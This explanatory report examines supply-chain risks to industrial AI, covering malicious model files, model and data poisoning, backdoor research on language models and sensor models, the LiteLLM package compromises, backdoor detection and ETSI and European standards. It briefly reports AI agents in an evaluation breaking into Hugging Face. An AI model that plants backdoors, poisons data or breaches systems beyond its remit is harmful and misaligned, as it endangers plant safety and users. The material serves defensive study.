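# Supply-chain and shared security risks in AI standards for industry

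## What is industrial AI built from, and who supplies it?

Industrial AI is software that learns from data and helps run physical equipment. It can forecast when a pump will wear out, spot faulty parts on a production line, or advise an operator in a control room. Factories and utilities often buy these systems, and the sellers have usually assembled them from other people's work, such as a model that another firm trained, data from several sites, free software libraries and rented computing. A system's AI supply chain is all the organisations and components involved in building, delivering, running and updating it. Each supplied part is called an AI component.

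A weakness in a component can pass through the supply chain into a plant. Because suppliers sell the same part to many customers, it can reach many plants at once. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have written a growing number of documents on how to choose, check and maintain these parts.

### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as a turbine controller. Engineers distinguish it from the information technology (IT) of an office, such as a payroll server. The standard American reference on protecting OT is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST opened a revision of the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

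The most important difference between office and plant systems is what happens when they fail. Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. For plants, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and rules out any security measure that impairs safety. For example, the strict access control that is good practice on a laptop could lock an operator out of a control panel during an emergency.

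OT also stays in service longer than IT, often for 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, while IT components last three to five. Updates are slow because the vendor and the plant both have to test each patch thoroughly, and the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Many plants run old operating systems that the vendor no longer patches. Sometimes only one vendor can service the equipment, and an owner who adds third-party security software without that vendor's approval can lose the support contract. An owner who comes to distrust a component may therefore be unable to replace it, or even scan it, for a long time.

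Attackers targeted internet-connected controllers at more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some utilities had to run their plants by hand, and some residents had to boil their water. Officials suspected Iran-backed hackers, though the attribution was uncertain, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The methods were simple. Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that much of the affected equipment should never have been online and had default passwords or none.

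Engineers use the Purdue model to describe where a device sits in a plant, with levels running from the machinery up to head office. The AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

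| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Supplies the readings from which models learn |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that drive machines | A lightweight pre-trained model flags anomalies on the spot |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
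| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Ordinary business IT | Language models and AI agents help to improve business processes |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which turn numbers into a forecast or a classification. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, though they may process data exported from the plant. An AI product that head office buys can therefore hold a lot of information about the machinery.

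### A generator and its invented supply chain

CISA and its partners work through an example, which they label fictional, of an infrastructure operator that loses time and money when an industrial generator fails. The operator considers an AI system that would detect potential failures 30 days in advance, leaving enough time to schedule the kind of outage that OT requires. The system would need the generator's historical sensor readings and maintenance records, and would have to process large amounts of data in near-real time. The operator's targets are a 25% reduction in downtime, a 15% reduction in maintenance costs and a 10% increase in overall equipment effectiveness.

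The exercise lists one risk, that a wrong prediction leads the operator to replace equipment too early. The opposite mistake, where the model gives no warning and the generator breaks, is at least as worrying. The listed stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment owners. The list includes no supplier, and the exercise does not specify where the AI comes from.

The following supply chain is invented, but each link is ordinary. A power company owns the generator and buys a monitoring product for it from an equipment vendor. For the product, the vendor's engineers downloaded a pre-trained model that another firm had posted in a public repository, and they run it with open-source libraries. They trained it further on vibration, temperature and maintenance records that the power company had pooled with other plants, since a single plant has too few generator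 failures for the model to learn much from. An integrator, a firm that assembles several suppliers' products into a working industrial system, installed the result on a server at level 3, next to the historian. The vendor periodically sends new versions of the model from its cloud.

### The five classes of component

The parts of that system fall into five classes: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. These classes come from *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a supply-chain guide that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from Australia and six other countries.

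An industrial AI model can be no better than the data it learns from, which consists of pooled sensor readings and the maintenance records that show which readings came before a failure. A firm can collect its own data or acquire someone else's. Either way, it tends to keep the data for retraining, often in a single store. CISA and its partners point out that an attacker who gets hold of centralised operational data can use it to plan a more precise attack on the plant itself.

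A model is the structure that turns inputs into outputs, using patterns from the training data. Buyers receive it as a package of files, mostly long lists of numbers called parameters or weights. Reading the numbers does not reveal how the model will behave, so NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that malicious changes can be hard to detect before testing.

Software covers the frameworks that build and run models and the libraries they depend on. There are often many libraries, and the power company in the example has probably never heard of most of them. Infrastructure and hardware cover the machines that run the software, including graphics processors and specialised AI accelerators. NCSC-NZ and its partners consider most of the risks here familiar from conventional computing, but accelerators have their own drivers and firmware, which give attackers more to target.

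Third-party services range from cloud storage to the development and management of an entire AI system, and they include the vendor's update service. A service is hard to inspect because the provider can change it after the buyer has checked it, and because the provider has its own suppliers. The provider may also share computing resources among several customers, so a problem with one customer can affect another.

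A single purchase can include all five classes, even if the owner did not intend to buy AI. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Their example is a device with a model that predicts grid frequency dynamics.

### Who is responsible for what

The generator example has five roles. The model developer trained the model and posted it. The equipment vendor adapted it and sells the product, and the integrator fits the product into the plant. The asset owner, here the power company, operates the generator and bears the consequences if it fails. A data custodian controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. A data pool has several custodians, since each plant is responsible for its own readings and someone must also run the pool.

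Documents written for AI in general divide these roles differently. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a standards body that now works well beyond telecommunications. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines a "Developer" as anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, and a "System Operator" as anyone responsible for embedding one in its infrastructure or maintaining it, including firms that do this for others under contract. The integrator and the power company are therefore both System Operators, although only the power company owns a generator.

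The same organisation can hold more than one role, and it can acquire one without noticing. Suppose the power company's analysts retrain the model on local readings to reduce false alarms. Under ETSI's definition, adapting the model in this way makes the company a Developer as well as a System Operator, so the provisions for Developers also apply to it, including those on documenting the system and testing it before release.

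### Supply-chain risk and shared risk

Supply-chain risk is the risk that a component or supplier brings a weakness or an attack into a firm's system. NCSC-NZ and its partners report that in 2024 somebody compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too. If the equipment vendor had used that library, the malware could have reached the power company inside a product it had good reason to trust.

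Shared risk affects many firms at once because they use the same component, supplier or pool of data. If forty power stations run the vendor's product, and one update leaves the model unable to recognise a certain kind of bearing wear, all forty lose their warning at the same time, even without an attacker. Several generators may then fail in the same few weeks. An electricity grid keeps spare capacity for the loss of a large generator, but it may not have enough for the loss of ten.

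One event can involve both risks, as the compromised library did by reaching everyone who installed it. The risks differ in who can see them. A careful buyer can examine its own suppliers, but it usually cannot tell how many other plants depend on the same model file, and its own tests would give the same results whatever the number. The attacks on water systems fall just outside this definition. They hit many utilities together, but the reported causes were exposed devices and weak passwords, which are bad practices the utilities had in common rather than a shared component.

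### Standards, guidance, laws and specifications

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the standards that industry uses. Their joint drafting rules define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a firm must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters think particularly suitable but a firm may decline and still conform.

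Under one ETSI provision, a Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider *shall* carry out a due diligence assessment and *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard. The power company would therefore have to investigate its vendor, but it could learn that the vendor does not follow the standard, buy the product anyway, and still meet this provision.

ISO/IEC also insist that requirements be objectively verifiable, and forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". AI security requirements are hard to write this way. ETSI, which has its own drafting rules, requires Developers and System Operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, but doesn't specify how strong an attack or how unusual an input they must withstand. It leaves conformity assessment to a companion document.

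ISO/IEC state that a standard is not binding in itself, but that legislation or a contract can make it binding by referring to it. In the European Union, following a standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity with a law. A law, by contrast, binds the firms within its scope whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

Government guidance is official advice, without the consensus procedure of a standard or the force of a law. CISA and its partners write that owners and operators "must" clearly define roles and responsibilities with their suppliers, but a disclaimer at the end of the document makes every action under it voluntary. In general, the word "must" is not a reliable sign of legal force. ETSI bans it from its documents except in direct quotation, while ISO and IEC reserve it for constraints from outside the document, such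 as a country's laws or the laws of nature.

A consortium specification comes from an industry group that sets its own procedures. At the consortium OASIS, an upper-case "MUST" marks what an implementer needs to do to conform, while a lower-case "must" can simply express an aim. When the market has an urgent need, ISO or IEC can publish the consensus of an outside organisation, such as a consortium, as a "Publicly Available Specification", which ranks below a full international standard. A standards body can also raise the status of its own text. ETSI first issued its AI security requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a European Standard that December, with 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standards.

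If the power company's contract with its equipment vendor requires conformity with the ETSI standard, the company can enforce each applicable "shall" requirement against the vendor. But the firm that trained the model and posted it for download is not a party to that contract and has made no promises to the company.

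## How can a bought model, dataset or library be corrupted?

The power company can end up with a corrupted version of the pre-trained model even if the firm that posted the model is honest and careful. An attacker can hide malicious code in the saved model file, alter the model itself, tamper with its training data, or break into the channel that delivers software and updates. These attacks differ in whom they affect first and how much the plant would notice.

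### Malicious code in a model file

To share a trained model, a developer saves it to a file, a step called serialisation. A file containing only numbers would be safe to open, but some popular formats, including Python's pickle, store instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when somebody loads the file. An attacker can add commands that install malware or steal passwords while the model still loads and works as expected.

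In the generator example, the malicious code would run first on the equipment vendor's machines, when its engineers open the download. If they pass the file on in its original format, the code would run again on the plant's server. The failure forecasts would stay correct, but the plant might notice an unfamiliar process on the server or a connection to an unknown address. A plant that watches its network has a fair chance of spotting such a connection, since a monitoring server normally connects to only a few machines.

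Attackers cannot put commands in a model file if its format holds only weights. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend such formats and say they rarely have significant downsides. They also warn that attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan, and reassemble them later.

The same agencies report that research in 2025 found malicious files still reaching popular model-sharing sites without the sites' checks flagging them. They give no number of files or victims, so the scale is hard to judge. The sites themselves are also targets. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, one of the largest.

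### Model poisoning

Model poisoning changes what a model has learned, and the file need not contain malicious code. The attacker may want to make forecasts worse in general or to cause mistakes on one type of fault. The hardest kind to find is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Without the trigger, the model performs normally and passes its tests.

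For the generator, the trigger might be an odd reading on one sensor, and the hidden behaviour a forecast of good health. A backdoor can help even an attacker who can falsify sensor readings, because a trigger can be tiny, whereas deceiving an uncorrupted model with a recording of a healthy generator requires consistent readings from every sensor. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a study of models that several parties train jointly, the trigger was a single low value from one temperature sensor. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time on average, and the model's error on clean data was 16.86, against 16.59 for a model trained without the attack. In principle, an attacker could also choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a rare combination of load and temperature, and would then not need to tamper with the plant.

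The power company would notice nothing until the generator broke down without a warning. Even then, its engineers would probably blame an ordinary forecasting error, because every predictive model misses some failures.

### Data poisoning

An attacker who cannot reach the model may be able to reach its training data. If a vendor pools data from several plants, someone with access to one plant's historian, the database that stores its sensor readings, could relabel the readings that preceded a failure as healthy. An attacker may not need access to a computer. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers played sound at particular frequencies to the vibration sensors on factory machinery while a monitoring system was learning. The system learned to accept abnormal vibration as normal.

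Earlier research on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. To test this, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team's standard was about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the larger models also saw far more clean text. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount.

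The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team wanted to make the model write normally until the trigger appears, then produce nonsense.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although in the largest model those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 after the trigger a noticeable breakdown, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model using a smaller dataset. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

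Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and more complicated behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a well-behaved assistant. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The vendor in the generator example does something similar when it retrains a downloaded model on pooled records, which may weaken a backdoor but cannot be relied on to remove it.

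### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can even make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

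The researchers found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits, which is much closer in size to industrial AI. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. When the researchers put the patch on digits they had never poisoned, the network misread 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, it misread 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the extra volume of data cannot explain the increase.

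Clarke and colleagues suggest that the cause is an ambiguity in the poisoned examples, where the trigger and the task always occur together. The model cannot tell which of them calls for the odd behaviour, and tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, rule the task out. The researchers put this into a simple regression model, in which the share *L* of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

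$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from the trigger). The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula is only a rough guide and does not explain, for instance, why one of the language models learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were 50,000 of them.

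Pooled industrial data has the structure this effect requires. Suppose an attacker corrupts the records of one power station, which all share a recognisable feature, such as a small calibration error in one sensor. The vendor trains a trial model on that batch, finds nothing wrong, and adds it to clean records in the same format from 39 other stations. Those clean records could then make the backdoor work. Clarke and colleagues did not test sensor data, and they acknowledge earlier studies in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. Still, their result is a good reason not to approve each station's data just because it passed a separate check. They propose removing the features that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

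### Tests on industrial models

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of the recent tests on plant data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 anomaly detectors to flag anything unusual, using recordings of normal operation from Secure Water Treatment, a testbed for studying attacks on water plants. They then added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal data and retrained the detectors. An engineer could cause the same problem by exporting the wrong period from a plant's data historian.

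The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and has a maximum of 1. Contaminating the normal data with randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of its size, or roughly 2,800 readings, cut the scores of four of the five best detectors by about half or more. The scores of some other detectors hardly changed. The table shows the largest fall in score for seven of the 11 detectors, across three methods of contamination and amounts from 1% to 10%.

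| Detector | How it judges a new reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network tries to reconstruct the recent sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded the surrounding data are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares the angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
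| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Compares it with a simplified summary of the normal data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits it takes to isolate the reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The nearest-neighbour method is fragile because it relies only on the fifth-closest training reading, so five attack readings in the training data can be enough to make similar attacks look normal. PCA is more stable because it summarises all the data, and a few bad readings barely shift the summary. But stable detectors can miss more attacks. The isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated training data, yet even with clean data it missed 42% of attacks, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

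An owner with trustworthy test recordings would notice this damage, because the detector does worse on ordinary tests. Ozbek and colleagues kept their test data clean and used clean data to set each detector's alarm threshold. In a real plant, the faulty export that spoiled the training data might also spoil the test data. The study covers only one testbed, and the researchers did not tailor the contamination to each detector the way a skilled attacker might. Modest random noise in genuine readings did little harm.

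A backdoor would be harder to notice. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted one in a fault detector for a simulated electricity distribution network. The detector tended to report real faults as normal operation when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger was 84%, compared with 87% for a clean version. A utility that had never seen the clean version would have no reason to suspect the lower figure. However, the study made assumptions that favour the attacker, who takes part in the training and can alter at least a tenth of the data, and the only evidence comes from simulation.

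The general pattern found in language models seems to apply to small failure predictors too, since researchers have planted backdoors in digit readers, engine-wear models and grid fault detectors with little loss of normal performance. But the figure of 250 documents comes from models that learned from billions of tokens, and there is no reason to expect the same number for vibration records. A generator model may have only a few dozen failures to learn from, so a handful of false maintenance records could do real damage. However, few people can write to a plant's historian, whereas anyone can publish a web page that a language model might later learn from. The choice of model also matters a great deal, as the water-treatment results show, and Souly and colleagues tested only one broad type.

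### Compromised packages and update channels

The best-documented incidents involve ordinary software packages. Most AI developers install libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of free software, and their tools often fetch the newest version automatically. An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version under the genuine name. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention a library that was compromised in 2024. This was probably Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package that attackers compromised in December of that year.

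LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to many language models, suffered two such attacks in 2026. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the March attack began when attackers planted credential-stealing malware in Trivy, a tool developers use to scan for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM used Trivy, and the attackers obtained a token that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM. Five days after compromising Trivy, they released two malicious versions.

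PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and the quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer without a bug that made it start copy after copy of itself. One developer's machine ran out of memory as a result, and he went looking for the cause.

Sources disagree on the attack's reach. Willison (2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, a smaller number and a shorter period than PyPI's. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems can download the same package many times. The analysis Willison relays also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious releases to be installed. A developer who "pins" a package to an exact version gets no new release until they choose to update.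 According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack did not affect users of its official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with pinned dependencies.

The project then tightened its release process, but attackers got through again in October. On 21 October, its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, according to LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that ended up in a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company spotted the mistake at the time and deleted the file, but never revoked the key.

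The October package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), and the official container images stayed infected for about an hour after that. The security firm Wiz, which Martin cites, counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. A customer who checked the release's signature would presumably have found it valid, because the official pipeline had produced the release.

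LiteLLM reported that in May 2026, attackers in a single campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. These included the package that the French AI developer Mistral provides for using its models.

For the generator, the danger again starts with the vendor. A power company that plans its updates weeks ahead would almost certainly never install a package that existed for three hours, but the vendor's developers might do so without hesitating. An attacker who stole the vendor's credentials could then use its update service to send a malicious program or a poisoned model to every customer. The plant's operators would see a routine update from their usual supplier. Network monitoring might reveal malware in the update, but the operators would see nothing unusual if it contained a backdoored model.

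No public account of these incidents describes the malware reaching OT, and there appears to be no documented case of a corrupted AI component disturbing a physical process. This is partly because LiteLLM handles requests to language models, which industrial firms typically use at levels 4 and 5. Stolen credentials could still give an attacker a foothold in the business network from which to work towards the plant. NCSC-NZ and its partners state that attackers are already poisoning training data, though they do not describe a case. The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because if a poisoned model concealed a coming generator failure, the result would look like an ordinary missed forecast.

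### What scanning and backdoor detection catch

File scanners look for commands that a model file has no good reason to contain. They catch familiar malware, but NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that malware hidden in new ways can still get through. File scanners cannot detect a poisoned model if the attacker changed only the weights, because the file then contains no malicious commands. Scanners also need access to the systems they protect, which makes them attractive targets, as the Trivy attack showed.

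PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware. In March it received 13 user reports about LiteLLM. It now advises developers to set a "cooldown" so that their tools ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. A three-day wait would have kept out the March and October releases. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions for them, and it works only if someone else examines or installs the package sooner and reports the problem.

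Finding a backdoor in a trained model is harder. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that forecast many sensor channels at once, cites earlier work that adapted 13 defences from image and text classifiers to this task, mostly with poor results. If an attacker poisons only some of the channels, the clean ones hide the signs of poisoning. Other methods look for training examples that are unusually hard to learn, but forecasting models learn poisoned examples about as easily as clean ones. Retraining the model or pruning parts of it helped somewhat, but needed data that the defender already knew to be clean.

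Obioma and colleagues look for the false outcomes instead of the trigger. To teach a model a false forecast, an attacker has to plant false outcomes after the trigger repeatedly. They prove that, for a model trained to minimise squared error, the backdoor shifts the forecast by exactly the average difference between the planted outcomes and what would naturally have followed. So an attacker can disguise the trigger and vary the individual outcomes, but some shared distortion has to remain in the data. Their method, SafeTime, searches each channel for patterns that recur more than they do at the same time of day on other days. It then replaces the suspicious values with estimates from the other channels before anyone trains the model.

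Across five datasets and four published attacks, SafeTime identified 99.8% of the attacked channels. For one attack, the average gain in success from showing the trigger fell from 0.644 to 0.013. SafeTime also found 351 of the 352 channels altered by a simulated attacker who knew the entire method and could test each poison against it beforehand.

These results are impressive but depend on conditions that a plant may not meet. SafeTime assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of the channels, and that the rest contain enough information to reconstruct the altered ones. It also relies on a daily rhythm. The test data on road traffic, weather and electricity use all have one, but a generator's vibration may depend more on its load than on the time of day. Access is the greater obstacle, because SafeTime examines training data and the power company bought a finished model. The vendor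 could run SafeTime on the pooled maintenance records, but it could check the data used to train the model it downloaded only if the firm that posted the model had published that data too.

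## Which security concerns do AI standards cover?

The power company in the generator example can check little itself, so it depends on what its suppliers did before the sale. The equipment vendor may not have checked the model it downloaded, tracked the pooled maintenance records or tested each update. Standards bodies and governments have written several documents about what suppliers and operators should do at these points. The documents overlap heavily on poisoned data and third-party models, but they offer much less on what to do when a supplier disappears or when many plants rely on the same one.

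### ETSI's requirements

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, is the easiest to examine because it is finished, free to read and consists mostly of requirements. ETSI groups these requirements under 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
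| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Only principle 7 has the supply chain in its title, but several other principles include duties that matter to a buyer of outside components. The next table lists the main duties and shortens ETSI's "System Operators" to "Operators". In the generator example, the firm that posted the model and the vendor that adapted it are Developers, and the integrator and the power company are Operators.

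| Clause | Who | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Both | Assess AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence on any external component | Shall |
| 5.1.2-6 | Both | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall |
| 5.1.2-7 | Both | Carry out due diligence on an external provider | Shall |
| 5.1.2-7 | Both | Ensure that the provider follows the standard | Should |
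| 5.2.2-6 | Both | Have cloud contracts that support compliance | Should |
| 5.2.3-1 | Both | Follow secure software supply-chain processes | Shall |
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component | Shall |
| 5.2.3-2.1 | Both | Assess the risks of such a component and put mitigating controls in place | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
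| 5.2.3-4 | Operators | Tell end-users before updating a model | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Include the sources of training data in the documentation | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Release cryptographic hashes for model components they share | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection | Should |
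| 5.4.1-1 | Developers | Provide security updates where possible and notify Operators of them | Shall |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again | Should |

### The generator under the ETSI standard

The vendor's first duty arises when its engineers download the pre-trained model. They have to assess the AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence "in line with their existing software development processes". A vendor without a good process therefore has to do little, because ETSI sets no minimum, such as scanning the file or finding out who trained the model. The power company has the same duty towards the vendor's product and must also investigate the vendor.

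ETSI allows a firm to use a downloaded model that came with no account of its training data if the Operator justifies the decision in writing. The clause therefore records a weak choice but doesn't prevent it. ETSI's example of a justification is that nobody else supplies the component, which is common in operational technology (OT).

The duty also falls on the wrong firms. The vendor chose the model, but as a Developer it must only assess the risk and apply mitigating controls. The integrator and the power company must write the justification, though they may not know that the product contains somebody else's model. ETSI requires every party to keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another, which should reveal the model. But the power company can complete its inventory only if the vendor tells it what the product contains.

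Re-running evaluations is a more practical safeguard. The vendor and the power company can't rely on the accuracy figures posted with the download, so they would need to test the model on generator readings it has never seen, including some that preceded real failures. This would expose a model that an attacker had made worse in general, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor. ETSI recommends hiring independent security testers but does not specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough.

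A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The vendor can use the published hash to confirm that it downloaded the same file the publisher posted. The check cannot reveal anything that went wrong before the publisher computed the hash. For example, a hash from LiteLLM's own pipeline would not have exposed the malicious October release.

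ETSI's rules on data records fit web text better than plant data. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". A developer with good records can then check whether a reported attack affected its dataset. However, ETSI requires developers to name their sources only for public data, and the vendor's most important data are private maintenance records from other plants. ETSI only recommends naming the sources of those records. The vendor must still keep an audit trail covering its datasets, but ETSI does not specify how detailed the trail must be. If one plant had been labelling failures as healthy, a vendor that did the minimum might be unable to tell which versions of the model were trained on that plant's data.

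The power company has to tell its end-users, here the control-room and maintenance staff, before it updates the model. But the vendor has to notify the company only of security updates. Helping Operators evaluate other model changes, for example by giving them early access, is recommended but not required. If the vendor sends out retrained models from its cloud without warning, the company cannot warn its staff. It would need a contract that guarantees a notice period and lets it keep running the old version in the meantime.

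In several places, ETSI requires Developers to keep records but only recommends sharing them. A Developer *shall* keep an audit trail of its design and maintenance plans, and *should* make it available to Operators. It *shall* test a model before release, and *should* share the findings. The main exception is that a Developer must disclose threats it cannot resolve. A vendor can therefore meet the standard without sharing its test results, so a power company that wants them should ask for them in the contract.

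ETSI acknowledges that some Developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models and leaves the details to a companion guide. In the example, that could weaken the duties on whoever posted the model. ETSI also names deep neural networks in the standard's scope. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include simpler methods, such as the isolation forest in the water-treatment tests, but a vendor could dispute this. This matters in industry because many anomaly detectors there are not neural networks.

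### The European draft on AI cybersecurity

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are jointly preparing a standard to support the cybersecurity article of the EU AI Act. Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is usually called prEN 18282. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and providers of other systems can choose to use it. The contents list, scope and first definitions are free, but readers have to buy the detailed requirements.

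A provider following the draft first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Next, it selects measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to fool the model, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model itself. The draft divides the measures for each into "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". CEN-CENELEC define detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks during training, deployment or operation. A control limits or contains the consequences over time.

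The examples in this table are invented, to show what the five headings could mean for the generator.

| Heading | Poisoned maintenance records | Poisoned pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit who can change records in each plant's historian | Download models only from publishers the vendor has vetted |
| Detect | Look for failures that one plant labels differently from the rest | Compare the forecasts with those of an unrelated model |
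| Respond | Stop distributing the affected version and warn the plants | Go back to the last trusted version |
| Resolve | Correct the records and retrain | Replace the pre-trained model and retrain |
| Control | Keep simple vibration alarms that do not depend on the model | Keep the same alarms |

The last three headings help mainly after an attack has got past the defences. This emphasis is sensible because most backdoor detection works poorly on sensor data. ETSI also requires a recovery plan and recommends being able to restore a "known good state", but it does not give separate measures for each type of attack. The European draft also fits the vendor's situation closely, because CEN-CENELEC describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components used in training.

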